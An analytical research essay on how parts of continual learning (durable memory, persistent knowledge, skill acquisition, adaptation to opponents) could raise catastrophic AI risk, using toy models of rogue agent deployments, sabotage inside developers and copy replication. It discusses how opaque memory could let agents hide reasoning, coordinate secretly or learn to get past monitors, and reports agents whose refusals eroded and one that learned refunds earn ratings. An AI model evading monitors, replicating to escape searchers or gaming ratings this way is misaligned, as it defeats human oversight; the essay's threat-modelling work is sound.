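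Competition may decide how much of this developers do. According to the 2026 post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly offer agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, especially if safer versions can do most office work. But open developers might release such agents, and the hardest research might require them. Companies could then keep the least restricted learners for their own staff and release only tested snapshots. In that case, the agents whose goals were most likely to change would be working inside AI developers, where sabotage could affect every later model.

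## Which part would raise risk most if it arrived alone

To estimate how much each of the four parts would raise risk if it arrived alone, one can take the baseline agent, improve that part to roughly the level of a competent employee, leave everything else as it is, and ask how much more likely each class of catastrophe becomes. Engineers usually do the reverse in what is called an ablation. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, they remove one component of an agent and rerun the same test with everything else fixed. Components interact, so a better memory might help one agent a lot and another not at all, and the result of an ablation holds only for the configuration tested.

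Nobody has made this comparison for catastrophes, so the reasoning has to start with made-up numbers.

### A toy model

Imagine that the six-month rogue deployment succeeds only if four things go right. The agents' records have to stay accurate (m), they need the right facts (k), they have to do unfamiliar work well enough (s), and they have to keep ahead of the searchers (a). If these are independent, the chances multiply, much like the factors in Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control score:

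chance of success = m × k × s × a

This example uses invented baseline values of 0.5 for memory, 0.8 for knowledge, 0.4 for skill and 0.2 for adaptation. Their product is 0.032, so the deployment succeeds about 3% of the time. The table shows how the success rate changes if one part rises to 0.9 and the others stay the same.

| Part raised to 0.9 | Starting value | Chance of success | Compared with baseline |
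|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.032 | |
| Durable memory | 0.5 | 0.058 | 1.8 times |
| Persistent knowledge | 0.8 | 0.036 | 1.125 times |
| Skill acquisition | 0.4 | 0.072 | 2.25 times |
| Adaptation to opponents | 0.2 | 0.144 | 4.5 times |

Raising a part from x to 0.9 multiplies the chance of success by 0.9 ÷ x, so raising the part with the lowest value helps most. Even with that part at 0.9, the deployment would succeed only about one time in seven, compared with 66% of the time if all four parts were at 0.9.

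The ranking also depends on how much each part improves. Adaptation has to rise from 0.2 to 0.36 to add as much as the better memory, and to 0.45 to add as much as the better skill. If the first version raised adaptation only to 0.3, the better memory and the better skill would each add more.

The ranking is different for a short attack. If the attack needs only skill, its chance of success is s, so raising skill takes that chance from 0.4 to 0.9 and improving the other parts does nothing. But the agent must have the skill before the attack starts, and it may already have it from training. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, compromised a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had hardened the network, and nobody had planted a route for attackers. If s is already 0.85 for such an attack, raising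 it to 0.9 hardly matters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described its simulated networks as lacking active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. We can learn about an agent's skill from a test on such a network, but little about its ability to adapt.

### When one part can stand in for another

The toy model assumes that an agent can't make up for a weak part with a strong one, which is often false. For example, search can replace much of persistent knowledge. Suppose an agent has absorbed 50% of the facts it needs and finds 60% of the rest by searching. It then has 80% of them (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8). To reach 90%, it would have to absorb 75% of the facts, which is a big improvement in learning for a small gain in success.

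Memory can partly substitute for skill acquisition. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a frozen model with an external memory that stores lessons from feedback a business already has, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to edit a draft. Memory might also help with adaptation, because an agent that reads an accurate history of the pursuit can reason about what the searchers will do next. In the toy model, better memory alone gives a success rate of 0.058. If it also raised adaptation from 0.2 to 0.5, the rate would be 0.144, the same as with better adaptation alone.

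Storing experience doesn't automatically make an agent more capable. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), an agent that organised its experience into reusable skills and checked when each one applied scored 15 to 19 percentage points higher on three kinds of task than a version that only stored its experience and looked it up. The simpler version also lacked other features, so the skills may not account for the whole gap.

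Two additions can also interfere with each other. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gave an agent facts from its earlier attempts at database questions, along with a plan based on what had gone wrong. The agent followed the plan literally, including a step that the facts had made unnecessary. It solved 58.8% of the questions within five attempts with the plan alone, but 52.9% with both. The difference is only three questions out of 51 and could be chance.

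### The case for durable memory

Seth Herd wrote in 2025 that adding memory to language models might soon lead to dangerous AI. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he argued that usable memory systems already existed in limited form and needed no breakthrough. He thought the main obstacle was that agents were too incompetent to direct their own learning, and agents have become far more competent since. DeChant adds that human memory does more than recall the past, since people with damage to the brain regions involved in memory also struggle to imagine the future in coherent detail. If agents were similar, better memory would improve their planning. But a language model can already plan in detail without remembering anything it has done, so the comparison with people may not hold.

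*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that whether an agent has memory often makes more difference than which model it uses. Even if that is right, it is little help in estimating what better memory would add here, because the baseline agent already has notes.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of one part alone. The researchers gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the versions that kept their history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly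 better solutions when it kept its history, and the two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with slightly worse ones.

Qin and colleagues also tried giving agents only written summaries of their earlier experiments. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, summaries from an unrelated series improved the final results about as much as relevant ones. The researchers conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate capabilities. Most of their comparisons used a single pair of runs, and a few half-hour problems can't show how much memory would help over six months. Still, the results give little reason to expect memory alone to transform AI research.

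The stronger argument for memory is that it can change what an agent tries to do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow separately. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Refusals also fell, from 36.3% to 5.6%, when software rearranged another agent's workflow to make it better at programming. The experiments used different models and tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the four kinds of change. They do suggest that the timing differs. Weight updates eroded safety gradually, while a customer-service agent with memory behaved steadily until about the sixtieth round and then suddenly got much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. *MemEvoBench*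 (2026) found that attacks on an agent succeeded much less often after the researchers removed its corrupted memory.

The toy model leaves out the chance that an agent tries to escape, because its fugitive agents are already trying. For an agent that isn't, the overall risk is that chance multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Better adaptation makes success 4.5 times as likely, and better memory makes it 1.8 times as likely. Memory would therefore raise the overall risk more than adaptation would if it also made the agent over 2.5 times as likely to try. Mallen worries that notes could turn rare misbehaviour into consistent misbehaviour, which would be at least that large a change. None of these experiments measured attempts to escape or seize control, so nobody knows whether memory would make such attempts that much more likely.

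### The case for general skill acquisition

The strongest reason to rank skill acquisition first is that an agent able to improve at anything with practice could improve at keeping records, finding facts and reading opponents. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an AI must learn from experience to automate a whole job. He wasn't ranking dangers, but the same ability would help with a dangerous project.

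In the toy model, better skill alone gives a success rate of 0.072. If practice also doubled adaptation, from 0.2 to 0.4, the rate would be 0.144, the same as with better adaptation alone. If practice improved memory or knowledge as well, skill acquisition would raise the rate more than better adaptation would.

Practice needs feedback, but an agent in hiding often doesn't find out what gave it away. Opponents also change while the agent is learning. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* that agents usually adapt by revising a library of skills, which becomes difficult when opponents are revising theirs too. Their method accepts a revision only if there is evidence that it pays off. It accepted far fewer revisions than a standard method and ended up closer to an equilibrium in both environments they tried. An agent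 that simply learned more from every encounter might chase changes that no longer mattered.

It is an open question how far one part would help developers build the others. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post in the series that Subramani and Arike introduce in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, lists it among the problems the series leaves unsolved. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for a part that would help, since an agent that kept getting better at it might eventually build a better memory for its successors.

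### The case for adaptation

The argument for adaptation is an inference from the evidence, and no particular writer has defended it. METR found that agents of early 2026 were weak at stealth and at modelling adversaries, and a long pursuit tests both. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a similar weakness even when nobody was hostile. Players had to adjust to partners they couldn't see, using only feedback that the whole group received. Groups of people reliably improved over repeated games, while groups of language models usually stayed at the same level over ten games, and some got worse.

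Attackers also seem to do much worse when defenders react. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites tests in which AI defenders that monitored a system and responded in real time cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The lower the success rate against a live defence, the more an attacker could gain from adapting to it.

But developers would probably sell the same ability to defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* points out that attackers and defenders draw on the same capability, so defence improves as offence does. If searchers with better AI cut the fugitives' new adaptation value from 0.9 to 0.45, the deployment would succeed 7.2% of the time, no more often than it would with better skill. Adaptation is also unlikely to arrive alone, because it needs some memory.

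### A shallow first version, and public alarm

Perhaps none of the parts would raise risk much at first if it arrived alone. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) finds that researchers have not yet combined the necessary pieces in one agent that keeps revising its understanding of the world as it acts, without losing what is still true. If the benefit comes mostly from the combination, a single part would add little. Nesov expects early continual learning to be shallow, which also suggests a small initial effect.

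A shallow version might make people safer if the job losses that Nesov expects alarmed the public and politicians by 2027 or 2028, before AI was capable of a takeover. The overall effect on risk would depend on how people responded. In the toy model, better skill makes success 2.25 times as likely, so new precautions would have to prevent more than about 56% of the catastrophes that would otherwise follow to lower overall risk. The figure is 44% for better memory and 78% for better adaptation.

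One commenter doubted that the public would notice this advance. He knew a university professor who, in early 2024, gave students extra credit for correcting ChatGPT whenever it failed to name him as the leading expert in his field. The professor believed that the students were teaching ChatGPT and that it would remember the corrections in other conversations. If people already think chatbots learn, real learning may not surprise them. Another commenter accepted that people would become alarmed but expected little benefit for safety. He thought that groups that want to protect jobs would have more money and attention, and that opponents of regulation could still weaken bills about catastrophic risk.

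The parts would probably also differ in how much alarm they caused. Office workers would soon notice an AI that learned their jobs, but better adaptation might show up mainly in security work, where most people would never see it.

### Ranking the parts by scenario

The table gives the most likely ranking for each class of scenario. Like the ratings of what each scenario requires, these are judgements.

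| Scenario class | Part that would add most risk | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack or act of misuse | Skill acquisition, but only slightly, since training may already supply the skill | A user who lacks expertise that the developer filtered out, which would favour persistent knowledge |
| Sabotage inside an AI developer | Durable memory, because it keeps a cover story consistent and could give the agent a reason to misuse its access | Memory that overseers read and correct, which would favour private knowledge of how the company works |
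| Rogue deployment under pursuit | Adaptation to opponents | Good records that let a frozen model work out new methods, or searchers who gain as much from adaptation |
| Runaway AI research | Skill acquisition, especially if it can produce new concepts | Regular retraining that does the same job |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Skill acquisition, even if shallow | Employers who mainly need an assistant that remembers their work |

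Across all five classes, skill acquisition would probably raise risk most if it arrived alone, provided it is general enough to improve the other parts. A shallow version would matter less for runaway research, and adaptation would then be the bigger danger in a pursuit. Durable memory could raise risk soonest, because companies already sell early versions of it.

### Does form matter more than kind?

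A rival answer is that how an agent stores what it learns matters more than what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that all the risks it discusses are much more severe if updates are opaque and can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Opaque memory would be even worse if many copies of the agent shared it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that risk depends especially on whether people can interpret an agent's memories and whether they can control its updates, for instance by undoing one.

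Opaque memory would weaken several safeguards. Suppose a company uses one AI model to monitor another, and the working agent has a memory that people can't read. If the monitor can't read it either, the agent can use information the monitor can't see. If both models have access, they could use it to coordinate secretly. An agent that could read and write this memory without producing text could also reason at length without anyone being able to follow. And if the agent learned from the monitor's verdicts, it would in effect be training to get past the monitor. A developer could prevent this last problem by discarding any update based on work that the monitor rejected.

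Whether overseers can read an agent's memory could matter more than which part improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that overseers stop three-quarters of dangerous projects when the memory is readable but only a quarter when it is opaque. With better adaptation and readable memory, the success rate is 0.144 × 0.25 = 0.036. With better memory in an opaque form, it is 0.058 × 0.75, or about 0.043, so better memory is now the more dangerous improvement, even though it helps the agent less when there is no oversight.

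This works only where overseers can see the memory. Inside an AI developer they can, so for sabotage, the memory's form may well matter more than its kind. For fugitive agents, text may even be the more dangerous form, because it is easy to copy and searchers can't read it until they capture some of it. *The Memory Trap* showed that readable notes can also mislead overseers.

An AI can easily store plans and facts as text, but if Byrnes is right, inventing whole new fields requires changes to its weights, which are much harder to read. Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning through the weights may be closer than people commonly assume. Deep skill acquisition is therefore the part most likely to arrive in the more dangerous form, as changes to the weights, which is another reason to rank it first.

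### An experiment that could settle the ranking

Researchers could test the ranking in a sealed simulation of a long pursuit, with live defenders who study each incident and change their defences. They could do this before the missing parts are invented, because people can supply them artificially. To imitate better memory, a person could keep a perfect log and give it to the agent at the start of each session. For better knowledge, someone could brief the agent daily on everything that had changed. For skill, the researchers could swap in a copy of the model trained on similar work. For adaptation, an adviser could tell the agent what the defenders currently expect, and GPT-5.4 made far better choices in hide-and-seek with that kind of help.

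The simplest version compares the baseline with four agents that each have one addition. Testing every combination would take 16 agents, but would also show which parts substitute for each other. *RPMS* (2026) did this on a small scale for two additions, rules and memory, in simulated household tasks. With a small model, the two together raised success by 23.9 percentage points, and testing rules alone showed that they accounted for 14.9 of those points.

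Finding which part would raise risk most if it arrived alone means adding each part to the baseline separately. Removing each part from a complete agent can give a different answer. If good memory and good adaptation can each make up for a lack of the other, removing either one from an agent that has both may weaken it only slightly, while adding either one to an agent with neither may help it a lot.

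The experiment would also have to measure whether an addition changes what the agent tries to do. Researchers could give agents ordinary work and an opportunity to misuse their access, without telling them to take it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already tests drift through memory and drift through tools separately. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes what an agent has learned, removes a single entry, and compares the agent's later work with and without that entry over five paired runs. The same method could identify the entry that made an agent misbehave. Repeating the tests with readable and opaque memory, and with a monitor watching, would show how much the memory's form matters.

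The main obstacle is the number of simulated pursuits required. If the toy model's numbers were right, researchers would need about 100 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of better adaptation at the usual statistical threshold, and about 1,000 per version to have the same chance of detecting the effect of better memory. They could need fewer if they measured how long each deployment survived instead of only whether it succeeded. If the perfect log helped nearly as much as the adviser, durable memory would be the more urgent concern, because developers are much closer to providing it.

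## Whether gradual arrival can still produce a sharp rise in risk

In practice, each part of continual learning will probably start out weak and improve over years, whereas researchers running a simulation could give an agent a perfect log or a well-informed adviser all at once. Gradual improvement should give people time to respond, but risk may rise less smoothly than the abilities behind it.

### Why the parts may arrive gradually

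Patel predicted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that continual learning would develop gradually, as in-context learning has. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and developers are still improving this ability. Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and he expected it to be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. The memory and retraining products of 2026 fit his prediction for that year.

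He also doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of its rivals. They could learn how the new feature worked by using it, then copy it and improve it slightly. Returns from experience would also diminish, perhaps following a power law in the number of agents at work. For example, if errors fell by a tenth each time that number doubled, going from a thousand agents to a million would cut errors only to about a third of their original level.

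Patel was writing about competition between companies, where fast copying prevents any one company from dominating. Fast copying is less reassuring for safety, because if rivals can reproduce a dangerous ability within months, many companies' agents will soon have it. He makes an exception for a complete solution that appears suddenly, which he says would be "game set match", a phrase he credits to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

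Such jumps have happened in the past but seem to be uncommon. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, examined 37 technological trends and in 2020 reported ten events that had each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier pace. They had looked for trends where a jump seemed likely, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. One of the ten was the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, so whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on the measure.

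### When the last part completes a set

In the toy model of a rogue deployment, better adaptation adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of success if it arrives first, but 51 if the other three parts are already at 0.9.

The risk could also rise gradually. If the other three parts are in place, the chance of success is proportional to adaptation, so if adaptation took five years to improve, the risk would rise over those five years. The chance rises more steeply if all four parts improve together. Raising every value from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the chance from about 1% to 6%, while raising every value from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it from about 24% to 66%.

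The sealed simulation of a pursuit could test whether risk would rise sharply when the last part arrives. If the AI needs the parts together, each should raise its success rate much more when the others are already present. If each part adds about the same number of percentage points in any order, the parts don't depend on one another. The final rise would also be smaller if some parts can substitute for others, as search can for absorbed facts.

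### When copies multiply faster than searchers can remove them

A small improvement can also matter a lot if it pushes a quantity past a threshold. For the fugitive agents, one such quantity is the average number of new copies each copy sets up before searchers shut it down.

Suppose a rogue deployment starts with 1,000 copies, and each leaves an average of 0.95 successors. After 50 generations, about 77 copies remain (1,000 × 0.95⁵⁰). If each copy leaves an average of 1.05 successors instead, there are about 11,500. If a generation lasts three and a half days, both outcomes take about six months. The copies in the growing deployment are only about 10% better at replacing themselves, and an improvement in any of the four parts might be enough to make that difference.

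Crossing the threshold makes less difference to a small group, which can still die out through bad luck. If the number of successors each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.05, a line that starts with one copy eventually dies out about 91% of the time. With 20 independent starting copies, the chance that every line dies out is about 14%.

Searchers may also react to growth, since 11,500 copies would be much harder to overlook than 1,000. If more organisations joined the search, the average could fall below one again. Researchers could test this in a sealed network where the number of searchers grows with the number of copies. A population that kept levelling off at a small size would be evidence against a sharp rise. If one new model raised the average from 0.2 to 3, the cause would be a large improvement in ability rather than a small one near the threshold.

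### When an advance releases unused ability

Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that developers have already built most of what a fast learner needs. A large model's weights store more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and its context window can hold a whole book, but the model has no way to store what it reads there in its weights. If developers found a way to do this, existing models might improve suddenly without getting any bigger. An overhang is potential like this that a small further advance could release all at once.

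Knoche describes two possible connections, both from the same group of researchers. Titans, from Google Research, adds a memory network that changes its own weights as the model reads, storing surprising material and gradually letting old material fade. Hope updates different parts of a model at different speeds, so the fast-changing parts can store new information first. In one test, models learned two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, they forgot the first language when they learned the second. A version of Hope with three update speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one.

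The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. The researchers also modified an existing model with 8 billion. Nobody had publicly shown that either method worked at the size of a frontier model. Cost could slow adoption too. Companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and they can't do that if each user has a different version. Knoche therefore expects that in early uses, many people will share an update, or one company will pay for a model adapted to its business.

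One commenter thought the main obstacle was data, because developers train models on books and documents but rarely on long records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. He suggested that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning without anyone knowing. If he is right, a new dataset could release this capability overhang without another invention, though it would be expensive to collect.

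The overhang may also be small. Notes already carry some of what an agent learns from one session to the next, and in Qin and colleagues' tests, agents that kept their history did barely better than those that started afresh. A better test would compare a frontier model that updates its weights with an identical model that has frozen weights and excellent notes. If updating the weights helped little, or helped only after months of further training, there would be no large overhang.

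### When one update reaches every copy

When one AI agent learns something, others might automatically learn it too, unlike a human employee's colleagues. Specialised agents, much like the agents in Kokotajlo's group, could bring what they had learned back to a central model for training, as Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. An ability that thousands of agents had built up over months could then reach all of them in a day.

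Sharing updates between copies of an AI can make harm arrive suddenly, even if the average amount stays the same. Suppose each of 10,000 copies independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of going wrong on any day. About one copy goes wrong each day, so overseers regularly have small incidents to study. Now suppose all the copies receive the same daily update, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making every one of them go wrong that day. The average is still one copy a day, but overseers would wait about 27 years on average for the first incident, and it would involve all 10,000 copies.

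Agents may become able to learn before they can share what they learn. *A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) describes a fictional company whose models can train themselves in narrow skills by January 2028. Its author wrote it in a day and does not consider it an accurate forecast. In the story, merging two of these models produces one that is mediocre at both skills, so each team keeps its own specialist. A year later, models can merge skills efficiently as long as they do so regularly. Gaining the ability to merge could therefore turn many separate improvements into one large one.

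Developers can reduce this danger by giving an update to 1% of copies and waiting before they release it to the rest. This works for faults that appear quickly, but a fault that takes months to appear could still reach every copy. Fleet-wide updates would matter less if merging continued to work badly, or if customers insisted on keeping their agents' memories separate for privacy.

### How learning could extend an agent's survival

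An agent's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it fails in a way that ends its task, given that it hasn't done so already. If the rate is a constant 1% an hour, the agent has a 50% chance of lasting 69 hours, or about three days.

Now suppose that the agent learns from its work, so that its rate after *t* hours is

hazard rate = 0.01 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*)

*T* is the number of hours it takes to halve the original rate, so a smaller *T* means faster learning. Adding up the hazard over time gives the point at which the agent has even odds of still running:

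even-odds time = *T* × (2^(100/*T*) − 1)

If *T* is 50, for example, this is 50 × (2² − 1), or 150 hours. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent survives all 4,380 hours of a six-month project.

| Hours needed to halve the hazard rate (*T*) | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting six months |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69 hours | Practically zero |
| 100 | 100 hours | 2% |
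| 50 | 150 hours | 11% |
| 25 | 375 hours | 27% |
| 10 | 10,230 hours (14 months) | 54% |

Lowering *T* from 100 to 50 adds only two days to the even-odds time, while lowering it from 25 to 10 adds more than a year. The chance of surviving six months rises much more evenly as *T* falls. Two observers using these different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same agents had improved suddenly.

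In the model, one part can be useless without another. If the fastest learner in the table loses everything it has learned every 24 hours, its hazard rate returns to 1% each morning, and it has even odds of lasting only about five and a half days. Durable memory would extend that to 14 months. The same memory would make no difference to an agent that doesn't learn, because its hazard rate never falls.

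Those searching for the fugitive agents would also learn. If the searchers improved just fast enough to cancel out the agents' learning, the rate would stay at 1% and the even-odds time at 69 hours. More generally, if tests showed that agents were at least as likely to fail late in a long project as early on, there would be no reason to expect this kind of leap.

### What time-horizon data can tell us

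Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the constant hazard rate to explain METR's measurements of AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR measures that length by how long human experts need, not how long the agent runs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that success fell with task length roughly as it would if each minute of human work carried the same chance of failure. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also implies that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as its time horizon, the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about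 a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, with a number *k* that describes how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. AI models clustered around 0.6, while humans were at about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but their *k* had barely changed. If *k* measures learning during a task, these models were making fewer mistakes without getting better at learning from them.

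But *k* may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than learning. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 1% an hour and the other half 20%. The average rate starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining attempts is about 3.5%, although no agent has learned anything. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and real tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

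*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of this kind can't rule out a hazard rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, but only if the start of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the results show that a long task can be harder from the start. Zhao also describes an anonymous analysis that used repeated runs in METR's data and found hazard rates that rose during tasks,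 though it relied on an assumption that can't be tested with those data.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The next table assumes that the trend continues and gives the chance of finishing a project that would take a person 26 work weeks. The last two columns use a constant hazard rate and the falling rate that Ord described.

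| Months from now | Task length at even odds | Chance with constant rate (*k* = 1) | Chance with falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | Under 0.001% | 0.7% |
| 3.6 | 2 weeks | 0.01% | 4% |
| 7.2 | 4 weeks | 1% | 12% |
| 10.8 | 8 weeks | 11% | 25% |
| 14.4 | 16 weeks | 32% | 40% |
| 18 | 32 weeks | 57% | 54% |

Although the time horizon grows at the same pace throughout, the chance of finishing the project rises from 1% to 57% in less than 11 months if the hazard rate is constant. With a falling hazard rate, the rise starts earlier and is more gradual. In either case, ordinary new models with lower failure rates would be enough to produce the rise, without anyone solving continual learning.

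A real rogue deployment would be much harder than METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and usually have clear success criteria. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

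*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizons in the table were 33 times too long for real projects, everything in it would happen about 18 months later at the same doubling rate. The delay could be longer, because Naam found OpenAI's internal figure had grown more slowly than the extrapolations.

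Errors in the human completion times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that such errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the table by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### When AI research shortens the gaps

The four parts could also arrive closer together than today's rate of progress suggests. Patel doubted that agents without continual learning could discover how to build it, but Kokotajlo argued in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that they only have to speed up the usual process of AI research. He reasoned that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and in a few years agents can write nearly all the code and analyse experiments well, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to between one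 and three.

This would take a fivefold speed-up. Suppose the four parts would normally arrive two years apart, so the last comes six years after the first. At five times the speed, the last would arrive about 14 months after the first. A regulator that needed two years to write rules for the first part would still be writing them when all four were in use.

AI research has begun to speed up, though not yet by that much. METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Doubling the pace would shorten Kokotajlo's 5 to 15 years to 2.5 to 7.5 years. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence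 that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines whether the research speed-up could reinforce itself. For that to happen, better models have to do more research, that research has to produce results without running short of computing power for experiments, and those results have to lead to better models. He found strong new evidence for the first step. On the second, he noted that research had roughly doubled in speed without hitting a limit on computing power, but thought a limit could still appear later. He also suggested that some advances may work only in larger training runs, which faster research can't replace. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

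The speed-up may also not extend to the abilities dangerous autonomous AI would need. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, whereas stealth and adaptation to opponents are hard to score. If research kept getting faster while progress on these abilities stayed slow, that would be evidence against compression. A missing part that requires months of real-world experience would also be hard to speed up.

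### Jumps in ability, risk and attention

People can mistake one kind of jump for another, partly because AI ability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same amount. A small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Time horizons have the same problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

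A sudden jump in ability can add little risk, for example if an agent becomes a fast learner inside a company that reads its memory, tests each update and can undo it. Risk can also jump while ability stays the same. A company could connect an existing agent to its bank accounts, or replace readable notes with a cheaper form of memory that nobody can inspect. Developers could also publish a model's weights, which would make it harder to cut off fugitive agents that use the model.

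Public attention can jump long after ability has changed, because AI companies use models internally before releasing them. An ability that grew steadily for months may appear to the public in a single day. Mowshowitz writes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one step. When Anthropic's internal models are included, progress is estimated to have become about 1.9 times as fast.

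Developers could tell these jumps apart by keeping old versions of their agents and running them through the same tests as new ones. If ability has risen steadily across versions, public shock at the latest release reflects only a jump in attention. If escapes from a simulated pursuit suddenly become common during that same steady rise, the agents have probably crossed a threshold or gained the last part they needed. The best evidence of a jump in ability itself would be a version that breaks sharply from the trend on many unrelated tests.
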